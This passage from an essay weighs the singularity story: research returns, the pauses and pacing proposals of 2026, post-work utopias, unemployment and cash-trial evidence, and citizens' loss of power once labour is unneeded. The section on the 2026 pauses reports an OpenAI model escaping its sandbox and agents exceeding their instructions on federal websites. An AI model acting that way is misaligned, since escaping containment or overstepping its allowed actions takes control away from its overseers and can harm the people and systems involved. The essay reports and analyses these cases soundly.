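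Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because easy discoveries would be scarce whoever did the research.

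He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of the steps in a program without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times faster. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has also come with only roughly linear improvement.

All of this is evidence that difficulty rises, but it doesn't establish that k is below 1, which also depends on how quickly research effort rises. In Thorstad's semiconductor example, research productivity collapsed, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because the industry spent so much more on research. Something similar could happen again if AI systems can supply the extra effort themselves.

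Thorstad has a stronger case against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It can't show that k will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

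But Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of a machine that exceeds humans by several orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. People could lose control of a machine well before it became as capable as the ones he considers implausible, so his argument casts more doubt on the singularity than on a loss of control.

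### What OpenAI's loss data add

Thorstad wrote in 2024 that growth in AI was likely to slow. In November 2026 Pachocki published figures indicating that it had sped up, as measured by pretraining loss. This is how badly a language model, after the first stage of its training, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code it had kept out of their training data.

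*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration conflicts with the expectation of steadily diminishing returns. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, imply that each further reduction takes more of these than the one before.

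However, loss falling seven times faster does not mean that progress is seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years in later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not capture, so the slow early line understates how quickly the models were improving. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

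There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, when OpenAI fixed the problem, two years of human research took effect at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use.

Broader measures of ability have accelerated less. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at an index that combines many tests and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once and then followed a roughly straight line. If AI systems were driving their own improvement with k above 1, the line should keep bending upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but none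 on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Some feedback clearly exists. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The loss data weaken Thorstad's prediction of a slowdown, at least for now. They don't establish a value for k, because they don't separate the models' contribution from that of people and extra chips. They also cover less than a year of faster progress at one company, which is the same weakness Thorstad found in Chalmers's example.

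### Technologies that people held back

The premise that people build whatever physics allows is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say "not yet". But some technologies have been within reach for a long time, and almost nobody has used them. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Dozens of countries have banned cloning babies, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby.

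Restraint has been less complete in heritable gene editing, which makes changes to embryos that their descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other laboratories did not quickly do the same. But in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

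Cloning and gene editing disprove the idea that a workable technology always spreads at once, so they are evidence against determinism in general. They are weaker evidence about AI. A country that refuses to clone babies does not weaken its military and loses hardly any trade, and a rogue clinic that clones one gains no power over anyone else. A company or country that holds back on AI may lose a great deal, so these cases leave the rivalry premise largely untested.

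There is public support for restraint. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No government has imposed such a prohibition.

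### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed computing environment for tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the second pause in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. It resumed training on October 1.

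So a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. But both pauses lasted only weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, so it is unclear whether a company could hold back for years.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it to. Amodei, who runs the company, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

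*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, estimates the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
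| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods have a larger effect, but only if companies apply them to every new model. Even then, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not independent. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician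 Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe option is to stop.

All these estimates concern small measures, so they are poor evidence that large ones would fail. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), another AI Futures Project publication, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. This view accepts the premise about physics but rejects the conclusion that society has no control over development.

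The American government has so far declined to use that control. In late September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Condon reports that Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. In this case, rivalry between countries had the effect that the premise predicts, though rivalry between companies does not always have it.

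### Whether the prediction helps to bring it about

Some critics argue that forecasts of inevitability are partly self-fulfilling. Investors fund what they think is coming, engineers join because they think someone else would do the work anyway, and legislators see no point in regulating what they think they can't prevent. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. According to *What if we just didn't build AGI*, the belief sustains itself because even if everyone privately agrees that racing ahead without safety guarantees is madness, nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others continue.

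Whether this charge is right depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies would both prefer to hold back together, but each would race rather than be left behind. Each will race if it expects the other to, so telling both that the race is inevitable helps to start it. If each would prefer to race whatever the other does, the forecast makes no difference, and only an outside authority could stop them.

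Much of the industry seems to be in the first position. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that intense competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. But praising a proposal is easy, and none of this shows what the Chinese government wants.

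The usual reply is that competition is real whether or not anyone talks about it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also rejects fatalism about the results, since he thinks the risks depend heavily on the choices of builders and governments. That leaves people with control over how powerful AI is built but little control over whether it is built. In November he still called stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable".

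Lifland accepts that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei and Lifland both want to keep authoritarian states from winning that race, but disagree about whether a deal with China is a realistic way to do it.

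## A life in which machines do the work

The singularity story's second claim is that superintelligence, if nobody stops it and it turns out to be safe, will do the work people now do for a living. This would create a post-work society, in which nobody needs a job because machines produce what people need. Writers imagined such a life long before there were computers, mostly as a liberation, but they differed widely on who would give the machines their orders.

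### Masters, states and owners

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined tools that worked by themselves. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He presented this as impossible, and took his examples of self-moving objects from myth. He was explaining why a household needed slaves, whom he described as living tools.

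In Aristotle's picture the master still gives orders, though perhaps not many, because the tools would work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others". Aristotle did not think much of giving orders as a skill. A master need only know how to order what a slave must know how to do, and masters who could afford a steward left even that to him and spent their time on philosophy or politics. This works as long as the steward is loyal and competent, but a master who knows only how to give orders is badly placed to judge whether he is, a problem Wiener's Roman also had with his Greek slave.

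In *The Soul of Man*, an essay first published in 1891, the playwright Oscar Wilde (1900) agreed with Aristotle that culture depends on slaves and proposed that machines take their place, which he called "mechanical slavery". Machines would mine coal, clean streets and run messages on wet days while people enjoyed themselves or made beautiful things. Wilde thought ownership was the obstacle. When one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, he keeps everything it makes and five hundred people go hungry. Wilde thought everyone would benefit if such machines were owned in common.

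Wilde wanted the state to run the machines and to make and distribute all useful goods. But he also wanted it to stop governing and become a voluntary association. He did not explain how an association that ran every mine and factory would avoid turning into a government, though he warned that people would end up worse off than before if governments gained economic power to match their political power. He also thought kindly authority was demoralising, because people under it live in coarse comfort, "like petted animals", without realising that they are probably thinking other people's thoughts. Sparrow made much the same complaint about friendly superintelligence more than 130 years later.

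In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) expected the standard of living in what he called progressive countries to rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, provided that there were no major wars and no large growth in population. He also expected temporary "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Eventually, he thought, people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

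Keynes viewed this prospect with some dread. He thought evolution had fitted people for the struggle to survive, and that winning it would deprive them of their traditional purpose. As an example of what might follow, he cited wives of well-to-do men who were already having nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their usual tasks. He also thought most of the idle rich had failed disastrously at living without work.

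Keynes said little about who would control the machines, perhaps because in 1930 every machine had an operator. He hoped societies would leave scientific matters to science, and that economists would become humble specialists, like dentists. In the future he described, people would still run the economy while working fifteen hours a week.

Incomes rose roughly as Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off, who took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Keynes's essay contains another possible reason. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours, and he admitted that relative needs may have no limit. If people keep working to stay ahead of one another,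 more productive machines will not by themselves shorten the working week.

Elon Musk told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, like playing sport or growing vegetables that one could easily buy. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, reports that in September 2026 Musk predicted a "universal high income" but also said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that Musk expected AI to increase the demand for human labour. Work could become optional while demand for labour rose if employers still wanted people who no longer needed a wage, but then machines would not be doing all the work.

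By December Musk was promising a "universal epic income" in five to ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, points out that Musk has not explained who would pay for it, and that the Tesla robots he is counting on entered production only in October. Musk has been clearer about control, telling Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over the company. Whoever controls the manufacturer would therefore command the robots, which is the arrangement Wilde wanted to abolish.

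Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more careful about the economics. He expects people to keep their jobs in the short run. He argues that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent becomes more valuable and expands to employ almost everyone. Even when AI is better at everything, people may keep a comparative advantage, which means that it is more productive to leave some tasks to them while the machines do what they are relatively best at.

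Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something worth paying for, but not that they will earn a living wage. Suppose a robot can do a gardener's day of work in an hour, and an hour of robot time costs ten cents. Someone may still hire the gardener, but not for more than ten cents a day. Amodei expects that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense.

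Amodei suggests several replacements and is sure of none of them. A large basic income might be a small part of the answer. A capitalist economy of AI systems could also give resources to humans based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. In that economy the machines would set terms for people, and no living person would need to give them orders. People would be much like a rich ward whose trustee no court can remove. Amodei concedes that all these schemes have many possible problems. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it deeply unclear whether existing institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

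### Why an income is not enough

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, has examined how a life without work would affect people, even if it went well. He is concerned with agency, which is roughly control of oneself combined with responsibility.

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent can set goals, act on them and take responsibility for the results. A moral patient can be better or worse off but does not direct its own life. Adults are both, while small children are mostly patients. Danaher accepts that robots cannot take away anyone's status as an agent. He treats agency more like a muscle, which wastes away if people stop using it. His argument runs as follows:

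1. Anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the founding values of modern liberal societies, such as the right to run one's own life.
2. Present trends in robotics and AI are likely to suppress moral agency.
3. Those trends therefore threaten some of the founding values of modern liberal societies.

Danaher spends most of his argument defending the second premise. He admits that losing one outlet for agency need not matter. Someone with a self-driving car, for example, no longer has to watch the road and can put that time and attention into something else. The threat becomes serious only if machines close all the main outlets, and he tries to show that they could.

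People would lose paid work first. Through work, people provide for their families, meet other people's needs and develop virtues. A basic income would replace only the wage. Danaher calls it in some ways an "agency-denying solution", because people would receive a benefit instead of producing something of value.

They might then turn to politics, as free citizens did in ancient Greece. But governments already use algorithms to find tax cheats and benefit fraud, and Danaher expects officials to simply approve what the algorithms recommend, like the minister who signs orders she cannot understand. In private life too, he argues, people are handing over decisions to services such as dating sites that choose their partners and devices that schedule their exercise. These services spare people the effort that would have taught them courage and perseverance.

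All of this could happen even if the machines were friendly and people had enough to eat. Danaher's favourite illustration is the film *WALL-E*, in which the overweight passengers of a spaceship have everything they want but make no decisions, while friendly robots carry them around and bring them snacks and entertainment.

The philosopher Berman Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher must also show that AI will be friendly instead of destroying people, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The first gap does little damage to Danaher's argument, because an unfriendly AI would leave people with even less control. The second is more serious, because his case about private life rests on a few early products, and people who wear a fitness tracker still have to do the running themselves. Danaher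 also acknowledges that his argument sounds fatalistic, and he hopes it will help to prevent the outcome he predicts.

### The cyborg remedy

Danaher took a more hopeful position two years later in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He wants to speed up the automation of work while limiting the automation of everything else. By work he means any activity that people do for an economic reward, which leaves out housework and most childcare. According to Michael Pitts's review of the book, Danaher thinks that between 10 and 40 percent of people might still have jobs in the future.

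In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2020), Danaher said he was not a determinist and that the outcome would depend on how societies respond. His evidence included research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that each industrial robot in the United States displaced between three and six workers from 1990 to 2007. That estimate covers only factory robots, so it does not show how many jobs AI will leave for people.

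The book lists five threats that automation poses outside work: blocking human achievement, making the world harder to understand, capturing people's attention, manipulating them, and turning them into moral patients. Danaher considers two ways to escape these threats.

The first is Danaher's "Cyborg Utopia". Humans came to dominate the planet through their intelligence, and machines are now taking over that role. People could keep it by becoming more like machines, through implants or closer dependence on outside devices. Danaher's example of a living cyborg is the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born colour-blind and has a device in his skull that turns colours into sounds. A person with enough enhancements could keep discovering things and solving problems instead of sinking into the passivity of the humans in *WALL-E*.

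Danaher takes this seriously but finds several faults in it, starting with its effect on work. Enhanced people would be efficient again, so employers would want to hire them, and the labour market would keep all its present defects. Workers might compete for implants that only the rich could afford, much as students now compete for qualifications. According to Pitts, Danaher also expects cyborgs to depend more on machines and to disturb humanist values, and doubts the technology will improve anyone's life much in the near future.

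His other main objection, which he takes from the journalist Mark O'Connell, is that companies or technical specialists would probably control a cyborg's replacement parts. Some people want to become cyborgs because they see the body as a prison, but they might only exchange it for a technological one.

The first fault also exposes a tension between two promises in the singularity story: that machines will do all the work, and that merged humans will keep up with them. Either might come true, but the two are hard to reconcile. If merged humans can keep up, many of them will be worth employing, and people who refuse to merge may struggle to find a job. If they can't keep up, merging does not solve the problem it is supposed to solve.

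### A life of games

Danaher prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people would give up competing with machines in the economy and take up activities whose goals and rules they choose for themselves. The word "virtual" is slightly misleading, because it covers chess, baseball and knitting as well as computer simulations. On Pitts's account of Danaher's book, an activity is virtual if its result matters relatively little compared with that of a struggle for survival or power. The feelings, friendships and moral duties involved are still real.

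Danaher borrows his idea of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought of playing a game as choosing to overcome obstacles that one could avoid. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would not be golf. In a post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Danaher also draws on the anarchist Bob Black, who wanted to replace work with play, and on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argued that games are good because achieving something difficult is valuable. This suggests how people could still achieve things when machines can do everything better, since a machine that reaches the goal by an easier route has not done what the player was trying to do.

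A basic income could make up for lost wages, but Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, asks what could replace the meaning that people find in their jobs. He draws on the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, who identified four goods besides money that people get from work: mastery of a skill, a community, a chance to contribute to society, and recognition from others. In the interview with Carroll, he argued that games can supply all four. Players become skilled, make friends and win respect, and they contribute by making other people's lives more enjoyable. Games are open to everybody, and people can keep inventing new ones forever. He conceded that competition would survive, since only one player can be the best.

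Contribution is the weakest of the four. A nurse knows that patients would suffer without someone to do her job, whereas a chess player's opponent can find another game. Danaher could answer that being wanted as a companion is enough, and for many retired people it seems to be. But his games do less to restore *moral* agency, which by his definition involves taking responsibility for things that matter. They restore it only if the players also have serious duties to one another.

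Pitts complains that the book does not explain how the Virtual Utopia would avoid the faults of the cyborg one, or how players would protect themselves from exploitation by the owners of the simulations. This complaint seems right, because O'Connell's prison argument applies to any world that its inhabitants do not own. A company that runs the place where people spend their lives could change the rules at any time. Knitting is safer in this respect. People who play such games may have full control of themselves, but Danaher's proposal gives them no power over the machines that feed them.

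### Bostrom's solved world

Danaher assumes that machines will take over jobs and then looks for other things people could do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose account of self-improving AI Thorstad criticised, considers a world in which machines can do those things too. He supposes that technology has advanced about as far as it can, that AI is safe, and that society governs itself and shares its wealth reasonably well. He calls this a "solved world" and asks what would be left for people to do in it.

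Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do other things. They exercise to stay healthy, study to learn, and choose their own furniture because nobody else knows their taste. In the deep kind, people could still do these things, but they would no longer have those practical reasons. A drug would give the benefits of exercise, including the good mood afterwards. A direct change to the brain would give knowledge that otherwise takes years of study. A machine that can predict its owner's taste would choose better furniture than the owner would.

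People would lose more than paid work. Most of what they do in a day is a means to something else, and under deep redundancy they would no longer need to do it. Even parenting is at risk if a machine can calm and teach a child better than its parents can. Bostrom doubts that machines could take over all of it, since part of the value of being a parent may lie in the relationship itself.

This goes further than Amodei's answer to the question of meaning. Amodei points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He might spend a day trying to bike faster up a mountain without caring that someone else is much faster. That is a good reply to shallow redundancy, but it is less complete if a pill could make the cyclist's legs just as strong by the afternoon. Cycling would then make sense only if the aim were to get faster *by training*.

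Bostrom thinks several things of value could survive the end of work. People could still feel pleasure and have rich and beautiful experiences. They could do an activity for its own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do, by choosing a goal that includes their own effort. And they could take part in traditions and relationships that give them reasons they did not invent.

The last group matters most for the objection that games are pointless, because some of these purposes are not arbitrary. If a friend wants a person's company, a robot cannot go instead. Someone who has promised to look after a grave personally cannot keep that promise by sending a machine. Some people may want a priest, a singer or a cook to be human, which could preserve a few jobs. Danaher similarly says in the interview with Carroll that people value an original painting above a perfect forgery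 because they care who made it. He adds that this is little comfort to most workers, since art has never employed more than a small elite.

These surviving purposes depend on other people caring about who does something. If everyone came to prefer the company of machines, these purposes would disappear too. Bostrom also considers using technology to make people feel strongly about a goal. This would cure boredom, but someone has to choose the goal, and a person with no reason to prefer one goal to another might let a machine choose it and so give up some control over themselves.

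Bostrom assumes that AI is safe, so in a fully solved world, machines would no longer need human supervision. If people still had to check the machines and correct their mistakes, they would have a very important practical reason to act. They would not be completely redundant, and the world would not be fully solved. People might still want to keep the final say for its own sake, which Pettit's account of freedom would support, but they could not justify this by saying it produced better results.

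### A town without work

Nobody has lived in a post-work society, so the evidence comes from people who lost their jobs or received money without having to earn it. The best-known study of job loss is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. It describes an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on a textile factory until the factory closed during the Depression. When the researchers arrived in late 1931, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment benefits.

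The team kept records on every family, collected accounts of how people spent their days and what they ate, and timed people on the main street. People did less of almost everything, though the team had expected them to use their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging, and political organisations lost members. Men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say what they had done all day. Women had less free time because they still had households to run. The researchers classed about seven in ten families as resigned, meaning they kept their homes going but expected nothing from the future.

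Danaher imagined that people without jobs might turn to politics, and Marienthal offers little support for that hope. But the villagers were also poor. Their benefits were small and ran out, and they could lose them by earning a little on the side. They were also living through the Depression in a society that expected men to work. The study had no similar village with jobs for comparison, so it cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money, status and hope.

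Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure to the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, a status, and regular activity. A recent experiment in the same place tested this. From 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a guaranteed paid job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start either at once or some months later, and reported the results in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023). Those who started first had higher incomes and did better on most of Jahoda's list, including status, social contact and a sense of purpose. Their physical health did not change.

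The random division makes this stronger evidence than the original study, though 62 people is a small number. The result shows that a job helps unemployed people in a society where most others have one. They might not miss having a job in a society where nobody had one, because much of the shame of unemployment comes from comparison with others.

### Money without work

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped found and fund, ran one of the largest trials of unconditional cash in the United States. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report how it affected work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois and gave them $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

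| Outcome | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Share of participants in the labour market | 2 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked by participants | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer a week |
| Hours worked by their partners | Down by a similar amount |
| Participants' income, not counting the payments | About $1,500 a year lower |

For each extra dollar participants received, their other income fell by about 13 cents. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and they did not move into better jobs. In a companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

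A German trial with more generous payments found even less effect on work. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years, and the German Institute for Economic Research helped evaluate the results, published in 2025. The recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, as the control group did, but were more satisfied with their lives.

These trials suggest that a modest income does not make most people give up work, and the German one suggests that it can make them happier. But they are weak evidence about life in a world without work. The payments were too small to live on comfortably and everyone knew they would end, so giving up a career would have been rash. Recipients also had friends and neighbours who went to work every day, and employers who still wanted them.

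The promise of a post-work society is plenty of money and no jobs. People in Marienthal had no jobs but very little money, and people in the cash trials had some money and plenty of jobs available. The idle rich come closer to the promise than anyone in the studies, and Keynes thought most of them had handled it badly. But he gave no figures, and rich people who live happily and quietly are easy to overlook.

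### Whether work gives people control or takes it away

Post-work writers think a life in which machines do the work is worth pursuing because work already denies people control of their lives. LSE Blogs discusses two of their books: David Frayne's *The Refusal of Work*, which attacks the culture of overwork, and Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future*, which calls for a society that lives on digital technology and a basic income. People could then choose whether to do paid work if the income were large enough, but the £3,692 a year that British campaigners had proposed is too little.

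Danaher makes much of the case against work in the interview with Carroll. Companies have replaced steady jobs with short contracts and outsourced labour, and they use surveillance to control workers from a distance, including many truck drivers. Technology has pushed people out of middling jobs and into either well-paid work that requires long education or badly paid work that is often physically hard. Work also takes over people's free time. Frayne once asked a twelve-year-old boy why he had joined an extra class, and the boy said he enjoyed it but mainly thought it would look good on his CV. Gallup polls have repeatedly found that most workers do not feel engaged by their jobs.

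In Pettit's terms, someone who cannot afford to leave a job is open to domination, because the boss can make their life unpleasant at will. An unconditional income gives that person a way out, even if they never use it. It would increase their control over their own life more directly than playing games would.

The reply is that these are complaints about bad jobs. Danaher agrees that nothing is wrong with the activities themselves. He objects to the conditions under which people do them, which he thinks are getting worse for most people. A reformer could therefore try to improve the conditions. According to Pitts, Danaher considers this harder than moving to a post-work society, because it would mean changing the basic rules of capitalism and restricting widely used technologies. Pitts finds this view short-sighted and expects workers to need unions as technology advances. It is also odd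 to reject reform as too radical and then recommend an economy in which most people live without wages.

People with good jobs may overrate what work does for everyone else. Danaher admits that he would deeply miss his own job, but points out that academics have unusual freedom and that many people find their purpose in families, hobbies and community life. The Marienthal studies give reason not to take this argument too far. The villagers of 1931 had families and clubs, but many withdrew from their clubs after the factory closed, and the participants of 2020 gained purpose and status from ordinary jobs.

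The evidence suggests that people benefit from structure, company and being useful, and paid work is the main way modern societies provide these things. Other ways are possible, but there is little sign that they appear by themselves when jobs disappear. Keynes thought societies should begin experimenting with the arts of life well before they needed them. Amodei is probably right that meaning is an easier problem than the economy.

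Work also gives people standing that a hobby cannot, because others depend on what they do. Post-work writers want to free people from their employers, but everyone would then rely on whoever paid them a basic income. A worker who dislikes an employer can at least look for another, while someone who dislikes the terms of a basic income would have to vote to change them. That assumes citizens would keep their power over a government that no longer needed their labour.

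## Political power when labour is no longer needed

Most promises of a life without work assume, without saying so, that people who no longer work will still decide how the output is used. Somebody has to pay Musk's universal high income, and the new policies that Altman expects a richer world to consider have to pass and stay in force. Both men assume that citizens will keep the power to claim a share of the output once their labour is no longer needed.

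Citizens of democracies have that power now. The argument against the premise is that they have it partly because other people need them:

1. Governments and firms look after ordinary people partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service.
2. If machines make the goods, bring in the revenue and fight the wars, that need disappears.
3. Rulers and owners then gain less from keeping people educated, healthy and free, and risk less by ignoring them.
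4. Governments and firms that still spend heavily on people fall behind rivals that do not.
5. Unless something replaces the lost pressure, ordinary people lose their power over those who own or govern the machines.

The size of the loss depends on how much of people's political power comes from their labour being needed, which the word "partly" leaves open. Someone who thinks elections, law and common decency are the main protections for that power can accept the first three steps and still expect only a modest loss. The loss will look much larger to someone who thinks elections and law themselves arose because people's labour was needed.

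### Why rulers and employers bother

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes the gloomier view. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies care about people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax collects more from engineers than from labourers, so it builds schools, roads and courts. Similarly, Silicon Valley technology firms did their programmers' laundry because an annoyed programmer could leave for a competitor.

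The "intelligence curse" is what happens when this incentive disappears. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the ones they have, then dismiss more senior staff until a few companies run without any human employees. Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and from the firms that use AI. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A steep rise in that share would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

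People often argue that some jobs are safe because customers will insist on a human, as most parents would for a teacher. Drago and Laine answer that parents would still want teachers, but governments would lose the incentive to fund schools. This overlooks that parents who vote can demand schools whether or not the government gains financially from them. School funding would then depend more on those votes, because the government would no longer have a financial reason of its own to provide it.

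Drago and Laine also take a historical example from the 2024 paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth spread more widely. Robot soldiers could concentrate power, as bronze weapons did, if only a few people controlled them.

### How losses in one place spread

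*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, in which people slowly lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture. Nobody needs to be greedy or hostile, and nobody seizes power. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also just by taking part, because an economy or an army made of people has to keep them alive and reasonably willing. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

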